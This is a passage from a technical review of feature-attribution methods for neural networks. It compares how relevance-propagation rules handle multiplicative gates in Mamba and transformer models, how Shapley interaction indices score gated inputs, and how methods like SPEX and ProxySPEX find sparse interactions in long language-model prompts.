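Later methods mix the rules. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts LRP to Mamba, a state-space model whose layers contain two kinds of product. Inside the recurrence, factors computed from the input control how much of the memory to keep, what to write and what to read out, and MambaLRP treats all of them as constants. An output gate then multiplies the result of the recurrence, and MambaLRP applies the half rule to that product.

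To test it, the researchers deleted parts of the input in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A larger area is better. On ImageNet photographs MambaLRP scored 4.7. An attention-based method designed for Mamba scored 2.7, and gradient × input scored about zero. Almost all of the gain came from freezing the recurrence: with ordinary gradients there, the score fell to 0.14. The output gate mattered less, but the result was the reverse of the one from 2019:

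| Treatment of the output gate | Film reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Ordinary gradient, which double-counts | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Gate as a constant (signal-take-all) | 1.58 | 3.59 |

Signal-take-all did worse here than leaving the double counting uncorrected. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that the half rule preserves the gradient's direction. Compounding may also matter, because the recurrence multiplies at every token, while relevance passes through at most one output gate per block.

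In transformers, the main dispute is over attention. Early versions of LRP for transformers treated the attention weights as constants, and the attribution graphs now common in work on language models do too. AttnLRP, from 2024, applies the half rule instead. It passes the attention weight's half of the credit back through the softmax by gradient × input, and on to the queries and keys, so a token that affects only where a head attends can receive credit. Baniecki and colleagues build some of their scores for pairs on AttnLRP.

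The problem of the two instruments that agree recurs at the softmax step. When the tokens' value vectors are identical, AttnLRP gives the attention scores no relevance, however much more weight the head gives one token.

Arras, Puri and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject and at least one noun of the opposite number stands in between. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and the plural verb, and counted how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

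| Model | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 29.2% |
| BERT large | 56.0% | 64.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 37.7% |

Random scores would reach 8% on BERT, 28% on GPT-2 and 24% on Llama, so either rule is a large improvement on gradient × input. The better rule depends on the model, and the researchers could not explain why. On GPT-2, a third method that also holds attention constant, ALTI-Logit, did best, with 86.7% and 88.5%. Of the three families, only Llama has SwiGLU layers, where the choice of product rule also matters, so its large gap may not come from attention alone. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so.

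### Relevance patching

Activation patching gives a more direct check because it measures what happens when a component changes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficient that LRP computes. It uses the half rule for multiplicative gates, holds attention weights constant, and takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

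The running example shows when the half rule should help. Suppose an earlier component supplies both the gate and the signal, and both are proportional to it. Removing the component lowers the output by 2. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 4, and the half rule correctly predicts 2. If the patch removes only the signal, the output again falls by 2, but now attribution patching correctly predicts 2 and the half rule predicts 1. In a SwiGLU layer the gate and the signal come from the same vector, so the first case is common, though a real patch usually changes a component rather than removing it.

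Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models with up to 7 billion parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, the prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again, and ends where the other's name belongs. Across 100 pairs of prompts, relevance patching agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did, most clearly for the outputs of feed-forward layers. For these outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

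This result is striking, but it isn't evidence about gates in feed-forward layers, because GPT-2 has none. Its improvement must come from the other rules, which hold constant the attention weights, the scale factors of normalisation layers and part of each activation function. Relevance patching also did better on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which do have gated layers, but all the rules changed at once, so we can't tell how much the half rule contributed.

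Because relevance patching treats attention as constant, it also predicts no effect from a component that acts only by changing where later heads attend. The task in this test depends on such components. Wang and colleagues had shown that in GPT-2 small, a group of "S-inhibition" heads suppresses the repeated name by altering the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output.

### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to keep that route visible while still freezing the gates. They describe both attention heads and feed-forward layers as lookups, which compute selection weights from the input and use them to take a weighted sum of values. Their method, UNPACK, fixes the selection weights from the forward pass, which turns the model into a graph of linear connections. It then sends credit backward both to the values and to whatever produced the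 selection. At an attention head, the query, the key and the value each get a third of the credit. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a value of 4 contributes 2, so each gets about 0.67. In a feed-forward layer the values are fixed parameters, so all the credit goes to the inputs that determined the selection.

The largest test covered five Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component's output affects the selections of later layers. They then removed that output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later feed-forward layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the decline in prediction was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers. However, the scores come from a step before UNPACK divides any credit, so the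 results support the claim that the size of a contribution to a selection predicts its importance but don't test the three-way split.

Most of the evidence on how to split credit between the gate and the signal comes from GPT-2 small. On the name task, the S-inhibition heads ranked first among the query inputs of the name-copying heads but only tenth among the key inputs, which matches what Wang and colleagues found by intervention. A rule that freezes attention and credits only the values can't distinguish query inputs from key inputs.

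Chen and colleagues also looked at the second mention of the repeated name, which triggers the suppression. They compared its credit for predicting that name with the credit a name gets in the same position when no name repeats. After adjusting for position, they found that the credit was 67% lower under LRP with constant attention, 89% lower under AttnLRP and 109% lower under UNPACK. This is the expected order if the suppression works through the attention weights, though they note that no correct value is known.

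In a test on 300 ordinary sentences, tokens were deleted in order of relevance, and each rule was scored by the area between the curves of the predicted token's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066 and LRP with constant attention 0.049. Constant attention had beaten AttnLRP on subject–verb agreement in the same model, so the ranking of the rules depends on the test as well as on the model.

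Chen and colleagues criticise LRP because different rules give different scores and there is no way to tell which is better. The equal thirds in UNPACK are open to the same criticism. Chen and colleagues' sensitivity tests vary other parts of the procedure but not the thirds. The tests also use GPT-2 and Pythia, which lack gated feed-forward layers, so none of them covers a SwiGLU gate.

### A division of the output

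A product rule divides the existing output and doesn't measure how that output would change with the gate. Like the Shapley value from a zero baseline, all four LRP rules give a shut gate no credit, because there is no output to divide. The half rule also gives the product g·s the same scores that LRP gives the sum 2g + s/4.

Better agreement with deletion tests does not remove this limitation. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small received high credit on nearly every prompt. On control prompts in which no name repeats, these heads still received high credit, whereas the heads known to matter for the task were credited much less often. Distinguishing the two groups therefore required scores from a second prompt in which the relevant part of the input had changed.

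## What do Shapley interaction indices say about a gate?

An interaction index assigns a score to a pair or larger set of inputs for their joint effect. The indices in common use extend the Shapley value, and the Möbius transform underlies all of them. Let f(T) be the output when the inputs in a set T take their actual values and the rest stay at their baselines. The Möbius transform gives each set S the score

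m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a single input, m is the change in the output when only that input leaves its baseline. For a pair, it is the four-term interaction. For a larger set, it is whatever part of the joint effect the scores of the smaller subsets do not account for. The scores of all the subsets of T add up to f(T), so the transform loses no information.

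In the running example (g = 0.5, s = 4), the gate gets 0, the signal gets 0 and the pair gets 2 with a zero baseline. With a baseline of an open gate and no signal (g = 1, s = 0), the gate gets 0, the signal gets 4 and the pair gets −2, because the half-open gate reduces the output from 4 to 2.

The drawback is the number of scores, which is 2ᵈ for d inputs and passes a million at d = 20. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, report that almost all of these scores are close to zero in trained networks and that usually fewer than 100 sets matter, but finding those sets is still necessary. Interaction indices instead shorten the list by scoring only sets up to a chosen size, here two, and sharing out the effects of larger sets among the smaller ones.

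### Three indices

Let δ(T) be the interaction of inputs i and j when the inputs in T are already present:

δ(T) = f(T, i and j) − f(T and i) − f(T and j) + f(T)

The three main indices average δ(T) over all sets T of the other inputs, with different weights. If t is the number of inputs in T, the pair scores are:

Shapley interaction index: Σ t!(d−t−2)!/(d−1)! · δ(T)

Shapley–Taylor index: Σ 2·t!(d−t−1)!/d! · δ(T)

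Faith-Shap: Σ 6·(t+1)!(d−t−1)!/(d+1)! · δ(T)

With only two inputs, T must be empty, and its weight is 1 in each formula. All three indices therefore equal the four-term interaction between the gate and the signal, which is 2 with the zero baseline and −2 with the open baseline.

The indices share three axioms. Linearity means that when two models are added, their scores add too. Symmetry means inputs with interchangeable effects get equal scores, and the dummy axiom means an input with no effect takes part in no interaction. For single inputs, a fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(b). The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four axioms for single inputs, but many indices satisfy all four for pairs, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

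The Shapley interaction index, the oldest of the three, satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. Under this axiom, the pair's score must equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. This suits gates well because it measures how much the signal's contribution changes when the gate changes from its baseline.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) kept efficiency and added a different axiom, which prevents an effect that needs several inputs together from counting towards sets smaller than the chosen maximum size. At order two, a single input's score is therefore m(i), its effect when everything else is at its baseline, and the pairs' scores account for the rest of the change in output.

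Ordinary Shapley values are the best additive approximation to the model in a certain weighted least-squares sense. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends this approximation to pairs. It picks scores for single inputs and pairs whose sum over any set T comes as close as possible to f(T), with an exact match when all the inputs are present and when none are.

### When a third factor is involved

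The differences appear with a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, and a zero baseline. The output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise, so any two inputs interact only if the third is present.

| Index | Each pair | Each single input | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction (with Shapley values for single inputs) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
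| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |

Random orders of the inputs explain the first two pair scores. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player, so the third input comes before it in half of the orders. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the two inputs separate, so the third comes before both in a third of the orders.

Single and pair scores can't exactly reproduce a function that is zero until all three inputs are present. Faith-Shap's −1/6 reduces the error and doesn't mean that any input lowers the output. Its scores add up to −1/6 with one input present, 1/6 with two and 1 with three. The Shapley–Taylor scores add up to 0, 1/3 and 1, and their total squared error over all subsets is twice as large.

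The Shapley interaction index inflates the total more as products get longer. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that for a product of n present inputs, the pair scores alone add up to n/2 times the output. A stored value that has passed through ten gates of a recurrent layer is a product of 11 inputs, so its 55 pair scores add up to 5.5 times what remains of the value.

These results make a pair score harder to interpret. Suppose a second gate h also scales the running example, so that the output is h·g·s, and h is fully open at 1. The output is still 2, but with a zero baseline the score of g and s falls from 2 to 1 under the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, and to 0.67 under Shapley–Taylor. Two inputs whose product is 1 can also have a score of 1 without a third factor. If the baseline for h is 1, then h never changes and the score of g and s returns to 2.

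A third factor, h, can even cancel the interaction in some indices. If h is −1 on this input and 1 at its baseline, as when a negation flips the sign of what follows, then g and s have an interaction of 2 when h is at its baseline and −2 when it isn't. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap weight the two cases equally and give the pair 0, although g multiplies s in both. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same cancellation in a majority vote among three voters. Two votes complement each other if the third is missing and duplicate each other if it is present, so the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, while their own index gives 1/3.

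Shapley–Taylor's own weakness is that it scores a single input only by what it does alone. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task. Each adds 1 to the payoff and every pair loses 0.1 through friction, but one person working alone achieves nothing. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.09. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, and since the scores must add up to the full group's payoff of 5.5, each of the 55 pairs gets +0.1, which makes the friction look like cooperation. Similarly, a signal whose gate is closed at baseline has no effect alone, so Shapley–Taylor gives it an individual score of 0.

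Looking at the values of δ(T) before averaging them can reveal a suspected third factor. In the example with h = 1, δ(T) is 2 when h is present and 0 when h is absent. Raising the maximum interaction size to three also works here, because Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap then assign 2 to the triple and 0 to everything else. But 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so methods for longer inputs rely on sampling and search.

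### Telling the gate from the signal

A pair score belongs to an unordered pair, so it can't show which member is the gate. In one film review that Dhamdhere and colleagues analysed, the interaction behind "won't be disappointed" made up 78% of the total change in a sentiment model's output. A reader will infer that the negation acts on "disappointed" from knowing English, not from the score.

Better averaging would not distinguish the gate from the signal, because the product of 0.5 and 4 is the same in either order, and so are the outputs when one or both are zero. The 0.5 is a gate because of how the network computed it, which cannot be determined from the four outputs. The single scores do differ with the open baseline (0 for the gate and 4 for the signal), but only because whoever chose that baseline had already decided which number was the gate.

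Baniecki and colleagues propose scores with a direction, which they call meta-attributions. These measure how much input j influences the attribution of input i. The method can start from any first-order attribution φ that works on masked inputs. It holds i at its actual value, treats φᵢ as the output to explain, and computes the Shapley value of j among the remaining inputs:

φ(j→i) = mean, over all orders of adding the other inputs, of φᵢ(i, inputs before j, and j) − φᵢ(i and inputs before j)

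The individual effect φ(i→i) is the score that i gets when every other input is at its baseline. Because Shapley values add up to the difference between having all players and having none, the pieces add up to the original attribution:

φᵢ = φ(i→i) + Σ φ(j→i), summed over all j other than i

Baniecki and colleagues also prove that several older indices decompose the Shapley value in this way, if each pair's score is split equally between its two members. For a product of three inputs, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. Shapley–Taylor splits this into 0 for the input alone and 1/6 for each of its two pairs, while Faith-Shap splits it into −1/6 for the input alone and 1/4 for each pair.

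Their worked example is f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a zero baseline. Writing I for x₁x₂², the scores are:

| First-order method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ → x₁ | x₁ → x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 |
| Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 |

All three rows separate the individual effect x₁ from the interaction. Applying the Shapley value twice without holding i fixed fails to separate them, giving x₂ an individual effect of I/4 even though x₂ does nothing alone. Integrated Hessians similarly count part of the interaction as individual effects.

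The direction of the scores is less convincing as evidence of which quantity is the gate. In the plain product g·s, the scores are equal in both directions, at 2 each for gradient × input and 1 each for the other two methods. With the Shapley value they are equal for every function, because each is half of the Shapley–Taylor pair score. The asymmetry in the other two rows comes from the exponent on x₂. If the network's input were z = x₂², the function would be x₁ + x₁z and both rows would be symmetric. If x₁ were squared in the interaction term instead of x₂, the larger score would be in the other direction. Neither change affects which quantity is the gate.

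An older directional index, the bivariate Shapley value, has a different problem. Baniecki and colleagues show that it scores x₁ → x₂ as (x₁ + I)/2, which includes half of the individual effect of x₁, so the score would not be zero even if x₁ and x₂ did not interact.

A first-order method that treats gates and signals differently does produce a meaningful direction of influence. Under the signal-take-all rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, the signal's attribution is 2 with the gate present and 0 with the gate at zero, while the gate's attribution is always 0. The gate therefore changes the signal's attribution by 2, while the signal has no effect on the gate's. This is the right answer, but we can apply the rule only if we already know which factor is the gate.

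The most interesting case is a network where the same tokens feed both gates and signals. Baniecki and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9. In one input, a minus sign precedes −5 and so works like a gate of −1. With AttnLRP as the first-order method, the minus sign's influence on the attribution of −5 was +5.38, while the influence of −5 on the minus sign's attribution was −1.95. The Shapley version gives the same score in both directions by construction, so the difference depends on AttnLRP's rules for passing relevance backward. The difference may reflect which token acts as the gate and which as the signal, but nobody has tested this on networks where those roles are known.

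### Meta-attributions in larger models

The tests on larger models check whether the method finds the right pairs, but not whether it gets the direction right. In the language tests, Baniecki and colleagues applied the AttnLRP version to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 21 prompts in which they had marked two to four interacting pairs, such as "not bad" and "false positive". When the model had to decide whether a recipe with honey butter suited a vegan guest, "honey" and "butter" had one of the strongest interactions. Repeated words, such as two mentions of "market", sometimes had negative interactions, which suggests that they were redundant.

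They ranked each pair by the larger of its two directional scores, which discards the direction. The first-order comparison ranked each pair by the absolute value of the sum of its two AttnLRP scores, so a pair whose scores cancel ranks near the bottom. Baniecki and colleagues describe the language study as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

The evidence on vision is stronger. CLIP and its successors score how well a caption matches an image. The test combined four photographs into a grid, named one to four of the objects in the caption, and measured the share of the total interaction that fell between each word and the photograph of the object it named. This share would be 0.25 by chance.

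| Method | CLIP, one object | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP-2, one object | MetaCLIP-2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Attention, with meta-attributions | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, with meta-attributions | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FIxLIP (game-theoretic pair scores) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
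| exCLIP (gradient-based pair scores) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The first-order methods have to score 0.25 when the caption names all four objects, because one map of the image can't match different words to different photographs. The comparison with the two other pair methods is more informative, and it shows that meta-attributions are about as good as the better one and take much less time to compute. Here too, the researchers measured only one direction, from words to image patches.

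In a third application, to the image generator FLUX.1, the method raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 61% to 80% on Pascal VOC images with several objects. The gain came from averaging each concept's attention map over different sets of other concepts, so it provides little evidence about pair scores.

### Tests against known grammars

A better way to check an interaction method is to test it on a network whose interactions are known in advance. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small LSTMs, with one layer of 20 units, to tell valid strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, which is hard to do without learning the rules. In the first language, the first two symbols must be identical. The second consists of correctly nested round and square brackets,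 and the third of palindromes. A good method should give its highest scores to the pairs that the grammar ties together, such as an opening bracket and its partner. The paper measures this by the average rank of those pairs, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1 and random scoring gets about 0.5.

They then applied the same test to RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Here each pair of interest was a word and its parent in the sentence's grammatical tree.

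| Task and baseline | Removing both | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical symbols, zeros | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Identical symbols, samples of valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, zeros | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brackets, the other bracket type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, samples that fit the remaining symbols | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Palindromes, zeros | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
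| Palindromes, samples of valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa, zeros | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, padding token | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The baseline mattered far more than the choice between the two indices. Both were close to chance on brackets and palindromes with a baseline of zeros, and nearly perfect with a suitable one.

The bracket task shows why. The best baseline replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, and all the other brackets are unchanged. Swapping one bracket of a matched pair makes the string invalid, and swapping both makes it valid again, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A vector of zeros doesn't represent any bracket, and the network's output on strings containing one can be almost anything.

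Two other methods that Jumelet and Zuidema tested, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians, had mixed results, although the paper concludes that both consistently fail. Each scored 1.00 on the identical-symbols task with one of the baselines, but their best scores on brackets were only 0.55 and 0.84. The study did not include Faith-Shap.

The ranking is also an easy test to pass. The "removing both" column shows how much the output changes when both inputs are absent, without subtracting their separate effects. The score is 2 for both the product g·s and the sum 2g + s/4, so it can't distinguish an interaction from a sum. Yet it ranked pairs about as well as the Shapley indices did with the best baselines. A high rank therefore shows that a method finds the right pair, but not that its score measures how far the inputs' joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects.

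Results on the artificial languages also didn't carry over well to RoBERTa, where the Shapley indices did best with zeros and no method scored close to 1. A perfect score isn't necessarily the right target, because a word may interact with words other than its grammatical parent.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) found a similar link to grammar when it measured interactions between pairs of words in BERT, which predicts masked words from the words on both sides, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The strength of an interaction depended most on the distance between the two words and their distance from the predicted word. At a given distance, words that were more closely connected grammatically interacted more strongly, especially in BERT. Words within an idiom usually interacted more than average. Singhvi and colleagues replaced the words they removed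 with padding tokens, so these results also depend on how the models handle such tokens.

### Inputs the model never met in training

A baseline can mislead by setting up a different comparison from the one intended, or by producing an input so unlike the training data that the output means little.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the first with the function (p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4, where the output is 1. From the baseline (2, 3), where both factors are zero, the pair gets 1 and the single inputs get 0. From the baseline (1, 1), the pair gets 6, p alone gets −4, q alone gets −3, and the empty set gets 2. They propose learning the baseline that gives the simplest explanation. In the running example, that would favour a baseline with a closed gate and no signal, which gives a single score of 2, over one with an open gate, which gives 4 and −2. This is a sensible default, but someone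 who wants to know how much the half-open gate holds back still needs the open-gate baseline.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the second problem in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They show an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. This bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

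Interactions are partly protected against such a bias, because it cancels in the four-term difference if every masked input lowers the logit by the same amount. An uneven bias creates apparent interactions between inputs that have none. For example, suppose the first masked input lowers the logit by 1 and further ones change nothing. For two inputs with no real effect, the four values are 0, −1, −1 and −1, so the interaction is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every such pair would get the same score, so a uniform background of positive scores is a warning sign of this bias.

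Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a linear map to the model's logits, so that the model's predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. They tested the correction on image classifiers, Llama-3.1-8B and decision trees. On brain scans, it improved two popular first-order methods. A single map for all inputs would do less for interactions, because its constant term cancels in the four-term difference and its linear part only rescales the logits or mixes those of different classes. They also fit separate maps for different fractions of missing inputs, which could remove a false interaction or create one.

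For text, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends replacing a missing word with a special mask token, arguing that this adds no unfamiliar signal. That is true only if the model was trained with the token, as BERT was.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) instead blocks attention to the missing tokens in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B, so they need no replacement values. But attention weights sum to one, so removing a token raises the weights of the others. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each and copies the values 4 and 2, for an output of 3. With only the first token present the output is 4, with only the second it is 2, and with neither it is 0, which gives an interaction of 3 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −3. If zeros replace the missing tokens' values and the weights stay fixed, the outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order,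 and the interaction is zero.

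## How can interactions be found among hundreds of inputs to a language model?

A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Computing exact interaction indices for it would require running the model 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times, or about 10³⁰¹. Most interaction methods can handle only up to about 20 words.

Finding interactions in longer prompts is practical only if we assume that few of them matter to the model's output (sparsity) and that each of these involves few words (low degree). If a hundred interactions account for most of the output, a few thousand well-chosen runs of the model may be enough to find them.

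### Masks that make interactions collide

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, built a search on this assumption that handles about 1,000 inputs. SPEX replaces some of the words with an "unknown" token and records one number for each masked prompt, such as the logit of an answer. If T is the set of words that remain, any such output can be written as

f(T) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(S), summed over all sets S of inputs

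This is the Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. The coefficient F for a set S is added if an even number of the set's inputs are present and subtracted if the number is odd. In the running example (g = 0.5, s = 4, zero baseline), F is 0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for the gate, −0.5 for the signal and 0.5 for the pair. With the signs applied, the four terms sum to 2 when both inputs are present and to 0 otherwise. Fixed formulas convert the coefficients into Möbius scores or any of the Shapley interaction indices.

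The Möbius transform describes the same product with one number instead of four, but it is sensitive to noise. A Möbius score for five inputs adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages all the outputs. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice for this reason.

SPEX reduces the number of model runs by using masks that combine several coefficients into one sum. Suppose a prompt has three words, and every mask either keeps both the first and the third or removes both. This takes four masks instead of eight, but it reveals only the sum of the first and third words' coefficients. To find out which word is responsible, SPEX repeats the four masks with the first word's state flipped, which reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that word. If one of the two coefficients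 is much larger than the other, the sum changes sign only if the larger one belongs to the first word.

On a real prompt, SPEX uses a random rule to sort all the coefficients into 256 bins, and the masked outputs give only the total in each bin. If interactions are sparse, many bins contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then flips various groups of words (55 groups for a 1,000-word prompt) and records which flips reverse the sign of each bin's total. This pattern would identify the interaction, but the small coefficients in the same bin corrupt some of the signs. Error-correcting codes solve the same problem for messages sent over a noisy line, so SPEX takes its groups of words from one such code, a BCH code, and uses the standard decoder to recover the interaction despite the errors.

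SPEX does this with three independent sortings. When it identifies a coefficient in one, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin. A 1,000-word prompt takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, less than a tenth of the number of pairs. The saving is smaller for short prompts, since a 50-word prompt still takes 27,648 runs.

The code also limits the size of the interactions. With the settings in the paper, the basic decoder is guaranteed to work only if the number of inputs in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

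### Predicting masked prompts

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, the R² with which an explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 random masks. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for film reviews, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for questions from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets.

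| Task | Inputs | SPEX | Best first-order method | Best fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too many pairs |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too many pairs |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too many pairs |

SPEX beats the first-order methods in every row, though sometimes only slightly. A plain regression on all pairs does about as well where it is feasible, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many inputs for that regression. Shapley values for single inputs do very badly on this test, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, because they have to add up to the model's output on the full input and aren't fitted to its outputs on masked inputs.

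In a removal test, each method selected the inputs whose removal should change the output most. On questions with 32 to 63 inputs, removing SPEX's selections changed the output more than removing those of any other method. In HotpotQA, annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer, so the interactions can also be compared with human judgments. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX contained a larger share of marked sentences than those from two indices that score triples. In one case with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

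One example is a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which is consistent with the model responding as it would to the classic puzzle. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to nearly zero.

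This is better evidence than a high R², because a prompt with synonyms is still a normal prompt. But it doesn't quite establish a four-way interaction. We'd also want to know what happens when only "pulling" and "lever" change.

### Trees in place of codes

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity, which they call hierarchy. When a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In samples from film reviews and image captions, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest.

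Gates produce some of this hierarchy automatically. In the running example, the gate and the signal each have a Fourier coefficient of −0.5, as large in magnitude as the pair's, although neither has any effect alone. A hierarchy of coefficients therefore doesn't mean that the gate or the signal contributes anything separately.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In the running example, a tree first splits on the gate and predicts 0 if it is absent. If the gate is present, the tree splits on the signal and predicts 2 if the signal is present and 0 otherwise. The Fourier coefficients can be computed directly from such a tree. At a split on an input, each set without that input gets half the sum of the two branches' coefficients, and the same set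 with the input added gets half their difference. For this tree, the coefficients are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, as before. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time, adding a split only if it improves the prediction. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do poorly on sparse functions without a hierarchy. For example, if a gate switches between 1 and −1 and a signal between 4 and −4, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict their product, so a first split on either doesn't improve the prediction.

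With the same number of runs, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, a sparse first-order regression, on four datasets with 60 to 512 inputs. Removing the inputs it chose also changed the output more. SPEX beat the lasso in the removal test only on film reviews, because it had too few runs on the other datasets. The total time fell by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for the image–text model CLIP, less than the number of runs fell, because fitting trees also takes time.

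*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves how interaction scores are computed from the trees. ProxySPEX has to keep its trees shallow or cut them short because the work of extracting Fourier coefficients can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes each interaction in a single pass over the leaves. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and also ran on more than 1,000 inputs.

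ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors by estimating the interactions in what the trees fail to predict. The noise in this correction grows quickly with the number of inputs n and the interaction size k. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million runs, so in long prompts any bias in the trees stays in the scores.

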